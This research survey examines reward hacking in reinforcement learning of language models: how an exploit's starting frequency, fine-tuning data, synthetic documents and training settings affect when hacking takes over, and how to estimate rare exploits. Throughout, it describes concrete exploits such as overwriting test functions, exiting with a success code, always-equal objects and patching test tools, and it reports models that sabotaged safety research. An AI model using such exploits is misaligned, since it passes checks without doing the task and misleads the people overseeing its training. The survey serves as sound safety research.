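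The rise in the hack rate from 0.09% to 79% may be consistent with conditioning. The untrained model was right in about 20% of its attempts at the training problems, so right answers outnumbered hacks by more than 200 to one, but that ratio pools easy and hard problems. If the model hacks at a rate of 0.09% on every problem, conditioning makes hacks less than 1% of accepted outputs on a problem it solves one time in ten, and all of them on a problem it never solves. Conditioning could therefore produce a 79% hack rate if the model had practically no chance of solving four-fifths of the test problems. Before training, it was right in about 12% of its attempts at the test problems, which is compatible with that. After training, at least 14% of its outputs were right, so true success had not clearly fallen.

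Conditioning fits the late stages of some runs less well. Outputs that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests became rarer, and outputs that only hacked replaced them. Both kinds earned the full reward, and this verifier accepts every right answer, so moving towards the conditioned optimum should never have made right answers less common on any given problem.

Deng and colleagues have the data for a better test. They drew 1,024 outputs per problem from the untrained models and recorded how many were right and how many were hacks. Dividing hacks by all passing outputs on each problem, then averaging over problems, would give the share of hacks that conditioning predicts. A hack rate of 0.09% gives about one hack per problem, which is too few to say much about any single problem but probably enough for the average. They don't report this share because they study when hacking becomes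 dominant.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks. They also count failed attempts to cheat and correct answers with an overly lenient run_tests() as hacks, so onset marks when tampering becomes widespread, not exactly when accepted wrong answers do.

A model that hacked more before training did not always reach onset sooner. All the runs started from Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B, so this comparison is probably between the two sizes, which also differ in how often they solve the problems. A developer therefore cannot tell from hack rates alone which of two different models will reach onset sooner, but making a given model hack more often could still change when it reaches onset.

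Their simulator treats training as a change in a few probabilities per problem, and ignores the network's parameters. It works as follows.

1. For each problem, estimate how often the untrained model gives a right answer, a hack or anything else.
2. Take the next problems in the planned order and draw as many simulated outputs for each as the planned run would.
3. Calculate each output's advantage as GRPO does.
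4. Update the log-odds of right answers and of hacks on all problems, including those not in the batch.
5. Repeat to the end of the run, and then simulate the whole run again to get a range of possible onsets.

If Δ is the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of a behavior on one problem, then apart from a smoothing term the update is

new Δ = (1 + η·A) · Δ + η·B

where η follows the learning rate. A and B depend on which outputs earned reward in the batch and on learned numbers that describe how strongly each problem influences the others. A amplifies or dampens a shift that training has already produced, while B can start a new one. Through B, a rewarded hack on one problem can raise the hack rate on a problem where the model has never hacked.

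Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of the 0.6B model, then predicted the onset for eight training plans for the 4B model, each of which they also ran ten times. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, using five runs of each plan to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much onset varies between runs that differ only in random seed.

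The 11.3% error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is, because it includes a plan with a low learning rate on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. This probably happened because hacking never reached half of the outputs, and the scoring assigns such runs the last step as their onset. Without this plan, the error is about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the other method.

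All eight plans had the same starting model, starting hack rates and conditioned optimum. The starting frequency therefore cannot explain any of the differences between plans that the simulator ranked correctly. Those differences came from the learning rate, the number of outputs per problem and the order of the problems.

Hacking began at an earlier training step when the model generated more outputs per problem. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance of finding a rare hack and then reinforcing it. But going from 16 to 64 outputs per problem also quadruples the outputs at each step, so the model may not have produced fewer outputs before hacking began.

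The order of the problems also affected when hacking took over. It did so earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems then came together late in the run, with few right answers to compete with the hacks. The researchers designed several orders to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation and tested them in new runs. With the same model, problems and starting frequency, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

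The recorded runs include KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but Deng and colleagues do not compare results between the two. In theory, there is little reason to expect the choice to affect where the runs end, because even at 0.01 the penalty for always hacking is only about 0.07, while passing earns 3 points.

A smaller set of 20 runs used another loophole, where exploits and correct solutions earned equal reward. The prompt showed example tests and asked for the most minimalist code that passed them, and the weaker check ran only those tests. Among outputs that passed the examples but failed the true tests, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at the start and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coded answers eventually dominated. On any single problem, conditioning on passing the weaker check would have kept the two kinds of error in their original ratio.

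Part of this reversal could come from the mix of problems. A genuine but wrong solution passes the examples only on some problems, while a hard-coded one can pass on all of them, so hard-coding would become more common overall as the pass rate rose on the hardest problems. The prompt also came close to an explicit request for hard-coding. But Deng and colleagues found that rewarding hacks on certain problems spread hacking to others. On the problem with the strongest such effect, the outputs returned fixed answers for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else, an approach that transfers easily to other problems.

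### Attempts that fail and attempts that pass

Starting frequency is a poor guide if it includes failed attempts, because only attempts that pass earn reward. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026), two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, could also replace run_tests() on LeetCode problems, and using this loophole again earned the same reward as a correct answer.

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B both rewrote the function in a large fraction of their outputs from the first step, far more often than Qwen3-4B. For about ten steps this mostly failed, because the new functions contained real assertions that the models' own solutions did not satisfy. Rewriting then declined, and for roughly 15 steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, rewriting returned, with print statements in place of assertions, and became the dominant behavior. At the end, Phi-4-mini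 hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. The same sequence occurred with all five random seeds for each model.

Wu and Tang call the early rewrites failed hacking, which may be too strong, because a programmer who hears that run_tests() will evaluate the code might well write a sensible version of that function. They also suggest that the models learned what makes an output pass during the period of honest attempts, and that this prepared them for the better hack. The simpler explanation is that rewrites with print statements were rare at first, received full reward whenever they appeared, and so became more common. The relevant starting point would then be the frequency of those rewrites in the untrained models, which can't be determined from the overall rate of rewriting.

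Two experiments tested whether a shortage of right answers causes hacking to take over. In the first, which used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. The second experiment limited how many right answers per step could contribute to the update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to hacking. Because the limit effectively gave right answers less reward than hacks, this experiment shows that competition between them matters, but it no longer tests conditioning under equal reward.

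Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put frequency and acceptance together. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge and no other reward, so an accepted trick earned as much as an accepted right answer. The tricks were 14 kinds of empty response known to fool judges, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind they calculated

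exposure = (how often the model writes it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

This product is the prior mass of accepted errors of that kind, averaged over problems.

Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the untrained model contained any of the tricks, and runs that started from a model with no added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on examples of the tricks to make them more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that if about 1% of the fine-tuning examples show cheating, that is enough for the behavior to resurface during reinforcement learning.

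Exploitation then took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure spread first. The first trick to spread could be predicted from the judge's acceptance rate alone in 6 runs and from frequency alone in 2. Frequency's low score is partly a result of the design, because four or five tricks shared the highest dose in each starting model, so frequency did little to distinguish them.

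Exposure also predicted the delay before a trick spread to an additional 5% of outputs. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took, and by then each trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The delay was more sensitive to frequency than in the secret-word runs, where a 17-fold difference in frequency between "ocean" and "forgotten" changed the delay only fourfold. Group size may be part of the reason. Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight, in which a rare trick almost never appears more than once, so its reinforcement grows in direct proportion to its frequency.

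Exposure did not predict the tricks' final shares. One trick usually displaced the rest, whereas conditioning would have preserved their relative proportions on each problem. In several runs a second trick later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once one trick fills most of a group, the average reward is close to that trick's acceptance rate, and only responses with a higher acceptance rate can still gain share. All the tricks earned the same reward when accepted, but their average reward per attempt differed, so over a long run the trick accepted more often had the advantage if the model still produced it.

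All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in their problem set. In 7 of these pairs, a trick spread on the hard set and none did on the easy set, and the opposite never happened. The judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

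EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a failed attempt to elicit reward hacking directly through reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### A task that checks two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether the share stays constant. In their task, right answers and hacks earn the same reward, and the verifier never rejects a right answer. They measured the rates of right answers and hacks before and after training.

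Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to replace. The right answer has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also includes a hint that ends in the correct two digits but has a mistake somewhere before them. A model that copies the hint passes without solving the task.

The researchers fine-tuned the very small model Qwen2-0.5B on demonstrations of which 30% were right answers, 30% copied the hint and 40% were wrong answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. Equal numbers of right and copied demonstrations would suggest a starting error share of one half, but the measured share was slightly higher. The last column below shows what the model would have produced if the share had stayed the same while the pass rate rose.

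| Outputs on test prompts | Before training | After training | With a constant error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Right | 30.5% | 2.2% | 44% |
| Accepted errors | 39.1% | 97.2% | 56% |
| Error share q | 56.2% | 97.8% | 56.2% |

The same change occurred in all five runs, which used different random seeds. It also occurred in five more runs that started from a model trained on fewer rejected demonstrations. In those runs, the error share rose from 61.2% to 99.5% and accuracy fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

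Differences between prompts cannot explain why the prediction failed here, though they might for the overwritten tests. This verifier never rejects a right answer, so under conditioning, average accuracy could not have ended below 30.5%. The fall is unlikely to have come only from poor transfer to new prompts, because the test prompts, though new, combined rules and inputs that the model had seen separately.

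In both sets of runs, hacks outnumbered right answers from the start. The result therefore fits the idea that the more common way of passing gains on the others, but copying may also have an advantage unrelated to its frequency, since it requires no calculation and passes whenever the model copies the last two digits correctly. Runs that began with more right answers than hacks would help distinguish these explanations. They would not completely isolate the effect of frequency because, as Moya and colleagues point out, changing the demonstrations can also change how the two behaviors share parameters.

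### Share, delay or neither

Short training alone does not explain why the share of ordinary bugs in MBPP programs hardly changed. The digit runs were far shorter than the MBPP runs, at only 320 outputs each, and their error share still rose by more than 35 points.

The kind of error is a more plausible explanation. Copying the hint, inserting a keyword, overwriting the test function or using a phrase that the judge wrongly accepts can pass on every prompt, while each MBPP bug was specific to one task. The comparison is not controlled, because the models and settings differ and the demonstrations had made copying common before reinforcement learning began.

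When rewards are equal, the base model's proportions have predicted the final share only for errors tied to a single task. For exploits that work across tasks, the base model's probability of producing an accepted attempt with each exploit predicts which one will spread first and, if the rest of the training is the same, roughly how soon. It does not predict the delay across different training plans, since changing only the order of the problems nearly doubled the delay. The overall hack rate before training is a weaker predictor because most of the hacks it counts may fail, as they did for Phi-4-mini, and because it can hide a few problems on which every accepted attempt is a hack.

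## Experiments that change the starting frequency

In Prime Intellect's secret-word runs, the words that the model already used most often took over soonest, but their initial frequency may not be the cause. "Forgotten" suits a story about an ancient forest better than "Tuesday" does, which could explain both why the model used it more at the start and why it spread faster. To separate frequency from other causes, researchers alter the starting model and then train it with the same reinforcement learning.

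An ideal experiment would multiply an exploit's starting probability by some factor k and change nothing else. At the conditioned optimum, the odds of an exploit against a right answer on a given prompt are h/g, so they would also rise by a factor of k. Researchers can't edit a single probability in a language model, so they use example solutions, documents or prompts, which can also change what the model knows and how well it does the task honestly.

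### A puzzle with an exact answer

*Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and another with the test. It has to return both, so it can edit either. With the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, an honest answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model rewrote the test so that it always returned True. Another changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

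The verifier runs whatever test the model returns. To measure true success, the researchers check the model's expression against the original numbers and target. The original test checks everything the puzzle requires, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with a file. The hack rate therefore avoids the disputes over labels that complicated the MBPP results.

The researchers first ran GRPO on eight off-the-shelf models, with a reward for passing the test and a basic formatting reward. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles.

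### Exploits that survive a filter

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's outputs before reinforcement learning. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were exploits. o4-mini had occasionally rewritten the test when it could not find a solution.

This filter conditions the teacher's outputs on acceptance. It removes failed outputs and keeps every exploit that passed, which divides the exploits' share by the teacher's pass rate. That rate was about 97.5% here, so the share hardly changed. If a teacher cheated equally often but passed only 10% of the time, the same filter would leave a dataset with about 12% exploits.

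Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B show what the exploits did.

| Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | Hacking after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Did not learn to hack |
| Fine-tuned on all 15,599 solutions | 85.0% of outputs, or 96.3% when always choosing the likeliest next token |
| Fine-tuned with the exploits removed | Near zero |

The last two rows are the closest anyone has come to the ideal experiment. Both versions learned the teacher's format and style of reasoning, and their training data differed by about one example in 80, so the exploits caused the later hacking. They may have shown the model that it could edit the test, made it more inclined to do so, or both. Either effect would raise the probability of the exploit.

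However, conditioning does not predict such a large effect. Suppose that, on every puzzle, the fine-tuned model hacked in 1.2% of its outputs and gave a correct solution in half. The error share at the conditioned optimum would be about 2%. To reach 85%, the model would have to solve only about one attempt in 500, or have almost no chance on most of the puzzles. Either is hard to believe, because the version without exploits reached about 78% true success under the same reinforcement learning. True success also fell as hacking spread, which conditioning cannot produce if the verifier accepts every right answer. A small change in the starting model determined which behavior became dominant, but the training dynamics must account for much of the size of the effect.

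The same data affected the models differently. Qwen3-8B also came to hack in most of its outputs, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. All the fine-tuned models started with a hack rate near zero, but that could mean one exploit in a hundred outputs or one in ten thousand, which would lead to very different waits before hacking became common. The differences can't safely be attributed to size either, because the researchers updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models but used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the 7B and 8B models.

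### Five, ten and twenty percent

The researchers built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 solutions each, varying how many honest solutions they replaced with exploits. They fine-tuned three small models on these sets and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The table gives the approximate hack rates at which the runs levelled off.

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% and 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
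| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

All three models started hacking latest when exploits made up 5% of the dataset. The dataset size and the amount of training were the same, so the proportion of exploits must have caused the delay. For Llama, the proportion affected only the delay.

The final hack rates do not rise in step with the dose. Going from 5% to 10% exploits multiplies their odds in the data by 2.1, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. If fine-tuning multiplied the model's odds of an exploit by the same factors, every output eventually passed, and all puzzles were alike, conditioning would take Qwen2.5-3B from 19% to 33% and then to 53%. Instead, most of the increase came between the 5% and 10% doses. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the same calculation gives 58% and 76%, well above the actual rates. Puzzles do differ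 in difficulty, which could make the final rate less sensitive to the dose. If Llama had almost no chance of solving four-fifths of them, for example, conditioning would produce a hack rate of at least 80% at every dose.

The proportion of exploits may also matter, not only their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in under 20% of its outputs after fine-tuning on roughly 190 exploits among 15,599 solutions, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on only 100 exploits among 2,000. *Countdown-Code* contrasts its results with earlier work on data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of bad examples is enough regardless of dataset size. But the small dataset also had only 1,900 honest solutions, compared with more than 15,000 in the large one, so the model may have hacked more because it was worse at the puzzles.

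The results for Qwen2.5-3B show that honest examples matter too. Without any fine-tuning, the model ended up hacking about 60% of the time. After fine-tuning on a set with 5% exploits, it levelled off at 19%. The 1,900 honest solutions in that set apparently mattered more here than the exploits, presumably because they made correct answers more common and gave the exploits more competition.

### The demonstrated exploit wins

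Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the models used. When Qwen2.5-7B hacked after fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, it edited the test file essentially every time, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, never edited the test file. It always changed the target, and in about 7% of its hacks it also changed the input numbers.

This would be expected if the exploit that starts out more likely grows relative to the others, since the examples made test editing more likely at the start. But the two models differ in size as well as in fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Running the 3B model with and without the examples and comparing the exploits would show whether the examples made the difference.

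The cheating spread beyond test editing. The researchers gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and showed them up to three of the tests. Among the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers or used similar tricks rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. A language model classified the outputs, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. So a developer who measured only the demonstrated exploit would underestimate how much cheating the examples had led to.

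### Telling the model about the exploits

A model can also learn that an exploit exists without seeing examples of its use. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on some of the company's real coding environments, which had three known loopholes. A program could end the process with a success code before any test ran, return an object that tests as equal to everything, or alter the testing tool so that it reports a pass. Some models read about these exploits in the prompt, and others learned about them from synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, added to the training text before reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack, and then also behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research.

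The documents and prompts seem to have been necessary there. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover the hacks without them.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They filtered a set of competitive programming problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and built in the same three loopholes. An exploit earned the same reward as a right answer. On problems this hard, a model that writes an exploit once in a thousand attempts could easily produce more exploits than right answers.

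Training on about 70,000 synthetic documents taught the models that the exploits existed. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25–30% of their answers, compared with 0–7% before. Their behavior changed much less. With no hint in the prompt, the original models never hacked, and the trained models did so very rarely.

| What the models knew about the exploits | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B |
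|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Description in the prompt only | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

Knowing about an exploit was therefore not enough for GPT-OSS. A description in the prompt probably made it try the exploits more often, so training could reinforce them. Even for Olmo, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration in the runs with documents only, by using larger groups of outputs and letting each update raise the probability of a successful token further. One would make these changes if the exploit were too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

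The Olmo and GPT-OSS runs differ in more than starting frequency, because the Olmo models were trained on the documents before any instruction training, while GPT-OSS was trained on them after OpenAI had finished training it. The table also has no row for training in the same environments with neither documents nor prompts, which would show how much the documents added for Olmo.

Changing the prompt gives a cleaner test in one respect, because every run starts from the same weights. Golechha and colleagues ran the 7B Olmo model with six endings to a prompt that described the exploits. The model learned to hack in every case, but sooner when the prompt asked it to. This fits the idea that a lower starting probability delays hacking without preventing it, although an instruction can affect more than the exploit's frequency.

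A model's measured hack rate also depends on the prompt. When the prompt explicitly described the exploits, the documents raised the hack rate of the GPT-OSS models before reinforcement learning, but generally not that of the Olmo models. Yet the Olmo models were the ones that learned to hack when trained without those descriptions. To forecast hacking from its starting frequency, a developer has to measure that frequency with the prompts that training will use.

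What a model learns with one prompt may not carry over to another either. In *Countdown-Code*, a sentence explaining how to override the test raised the hacking rate to nearly 100% during training. Once the researchers removed the sentence, hacking almost disappeared.

### Approval and disapproval

Training on synthetic documents can also vary a model's beliefs about reward hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. They then ran reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt for both this model and the original one contained hints about the exploits.

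The model that had read the documents learned to hack sooner and more reliably. Nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, while some runs of the original model never learned to hack. In the runs that did learn, both models ended at a hack rate of about 100%. Conditioning predicts this final rate regardless of the starting frequency, because a correct program fails an incorrect test, so g is close to zero and practically everything that passes is an exploit. The experiment can therefore show an effect on how soon and how reliably hacking appears, but not on the final mix of right answers and exploits.

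Each run went through the problems only once, so the delay cannot depend on practice with particular problems. Hacking spread from the problems where it had already earned reward to new ones. Jose and Stastny attribute the earlier onset to both the factual knowledge in the documents and the documents' favorable tone, but their design cannot separate the two.

Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to separating them in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote one set of documents in which Claude always hacks and another in which it never does. Neither set demonstrated a hack, and words related to reward hacking were about equally common in both. The table shows results for a small Claude model after brief training on answer formatting.

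| Documents | Attempts to overwrite the tests | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0 |
| Claude never hacks | 0.01% | 0 |
| Claude always hacks | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Documents that describe how Claude behaves can change how often it attempts an exploit, even when they contain no examples to copy. The two sets of documents were not perfectly matched, since the one in which Claude always hacks was larger and made extra claims about maximizing reward. Later, more realistic training removed the increase in test overwriting.

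These documents also affected what the models learned from reinforcement learning, in ways that starting frequency did not show. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the models to be helpful after training them on the documents, which left all of them with very little reasoning about how to get reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both intended solutions and hacks. Hacking increased in all the models, but the one trained on documents saying that Claude always hacks reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

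Document training also made the models worse at writing correct Python functions. In a later reinforcement learning run, this alone would raise the error share, because g would fall even if h stayed the same. If researchers report only the hack rate, readers cannot tell whether a model has become more inclined to cheat or worse at the task.

### Trying to make exploits rarer

If a higher starting frequency causes more hacking, a lower one should cause less. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried to lower the starting frequency by training GPT-OSS 20B to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. The training combined synthetic documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution. The researchers then trained the models in hackable coding environments.

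Hacking was measured on versions of standard programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Without the constitution, the hack rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution still learned to hack, and rewarding adherence to the constitution during about a quarter of the later training did not reduce hacking either.

These results are weaker evidence against an effect of starting frequency than they seem, because the constitution did not lower the frequency on all tasks. On one of the two sets of coding tasks, the models hacked about as often as the original model from the start. On single-turn writing tasks that reveal how a grader will score the answer, they hacked less than the original before the coding runs and about half as much after them. The constitution apparently changed behavior mainly in conversations like those used to teach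 it, while the later training rewarded hacking in a different setting.

Partway through training, after their model had learned to hack, Yudelson and Ivanov gave it a prompt that told it never to hack under any circumstances. The hack rate fell briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning. As long as some exploits remained and still earned reward, training could make them common again.

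### Why the same treatment affects models differently

EleutherAI compared model families by fine-tuning them on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then testing them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

The two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits, but differed in how readily they used them without being asked. EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains why its attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mostly with smaller Qwen 3 models, had made so little progress. The explanation is plausible, but EleutherAI had not yet tested it by running the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS. Part of the slow rise in apparent hacking during the Qwen runs also came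 from honest programs with bugs that weak tests had missed.

Other experiments make it hard to rank the families in general. GPT-OSS generalized readily from examples of exploits but did not learn to hack from documents about them, whereas Qwen3-8B learned to hack after fine-tuning on o4-mini's mostly honest solutions. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS 120B discovered exploits through reinforcement learning without examples or documents, in a wide range of hackable environments and with a curriculum that encouraged exploration. They designed one environment so that no single trick would always work, but the model replaced the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success.

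Kimi K2.5, a larger open-weight model, was less successful at learning to hack in the same project. Yudelson and Ivanov attribute this partly to a lower starting tendency to hack and partly to trouble finding good training settings. The second explanation is a serious alternative to the first, since Deng and colleagues found that changing the training settings alone could greatly shift when hacking became dominant.

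## Estimating hacks too rare to observe

A developer can use an exploit's starting frequency as a forecast only if they can measure it. Most exploits in the experiments so far were common enough to count, or became common enough after researchers trained the model on examples. An exploit that matters in a long training run may be rarer than one in 10,000 outputs, in which case a few thousand samples will probably contain none.

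### What a clean sample rules out

If an exploit has probability p in each output, the chance that n independent samples contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no exploit in n samples, when its true rate is p, falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for judging reports of zero complications when n is above 30.

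After 10,000 clean samples, the exploit's rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Training runs draw many more than 10,000 outputs. Lyu and colleagues sampled each starting model 4,000 times per problem set, and each of their runs then drew 76,800 outputs. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a run that drew about 205,000 outputs over 200 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight outputs per prompt. A run in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, drew 640,000. At a rate of 0.03%, an exploit would appear about 190 times among 640,000 outputs, even if training did nothing to encourage it.

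To be 95% confident that an exploit has at most a 5% chance of appearing in a run, a developer would need 60 clean samples for every output in the run. For the largest of these runs, that is about 38 million samples. This calculation assumes that training on other outputs does not make the exploit more likely.

The bound also applies only to the average over prompts. With 16 clean samples on each of 250 tasks (4,000 in total), it puts the average rate below 0.075%, but the rate on any one task could still be 17%. The MBPP audit, which drew 16 programs per task, had this weakness.

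Only samples that pass the verifier help estimate the share of exploits at the conditioned optimum. If m samples pass and none is an exploit, exploits make up less than about 3/m of passing outputs, with 95% confidence. On a prompt that the base model passes once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 samples contain about ten passes. Even if none of the ten is an exploit, exploits could make up a quarter of the conditioned model's outputs. Finding no exploits in a fixed number of samples is therefore weakest as evidence on hard prompts, where the fewest samples pass.

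Plain sampling is still good enough for many short runs. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a trick took hold within 300 steps only if the starting model could be expected to get at least 1.92 rewards from it per step of 256 outputs, a rate of 0.75%. At that rate, 4,000 samples would contain about 30 rewarded examples. The test-overwriting exploit in Deng and colleagues' runs started at 0.09%, so it would appear three or four times in 4,000 samples.

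### Sampling from a different model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always give zero hits. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from another distribution, called the proposal, under which the event is common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each hit:

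estimate = (1/n) · Σ hit(y) · base(y) / proposal(y)

Suppose the base model starts its reasoning with "I could fool the tests" in one of every million outputs, and writes an exploit in half of those. The probability of an exploit by this route is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it would appear about once in two million plain samples. Now take a proposal that starts half of its outputs with that phrase and is otherwise the same as the base model. Among 100 samples from the proposal, about 50 have the phrase and 25 of those are exploits. Each exploit is weighted by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the proposal, which is 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is then 25 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 100 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the true probability.

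The method can fail if the model can also produce the exploit in another way. Suppose the base model also writes the exploit in one of every 20,000 outputs that start normally. The true rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from normal openings. The 50 normal samples from the proposal will contain no such exploit 399 times out of 400, and the estimate will still be 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too low. In the remaining case, a single hit with a weight of 2 gives an estimate of 0.02, about 400 times too high. The estimate is right on average, but almost every individual estimate is far too low.

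Importance sampling can be very efficient with a good proposal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often safety-trained open models give harmful answers. The proposal was a version of the model with a vector added to its internal activations to make refusals less likely, blended with the original model to limit the importance weights. This method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

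They also found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If exploits are as sensitive to wording, a developer who audits with slightly different prompts from those used in training could get a very misleading estimate of the exploit rate. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on models that do not reason before answering.

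In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model until the event becomes common. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. When the event was that particular tokens appeared, and its probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to make the proposal. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

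The main difficulty, as in the example above, was that the optimization that makes an event common can also concentrate the proposal on the few ways of producing it that are easiest to find. Yang and colleagues counter this by penalizing distance from the base model, and they strengthen the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the importance weights. A reward hack is a harder target than a token because a model can write the same exploit in many different ways, after many different lines of reasoning.

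### Early exploits without exploit reasoning

In 2026, EleutherAI researchers applied importance sampling to reward hacking. They hoped to show that an exploit was so rare relative to the number of outputs in a run that training would be very unlikely to find it. They used about 1,200 programming problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own vulnerable verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether the program was correct. Every problem contained a hint about its loophole, sometimes as a fake debugging log.

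The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on 14 types of exploit, then measured how often it used 10 other types at successive checkpoints. They chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because it was cheaper, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided technical problems with their reinforcement learning software.

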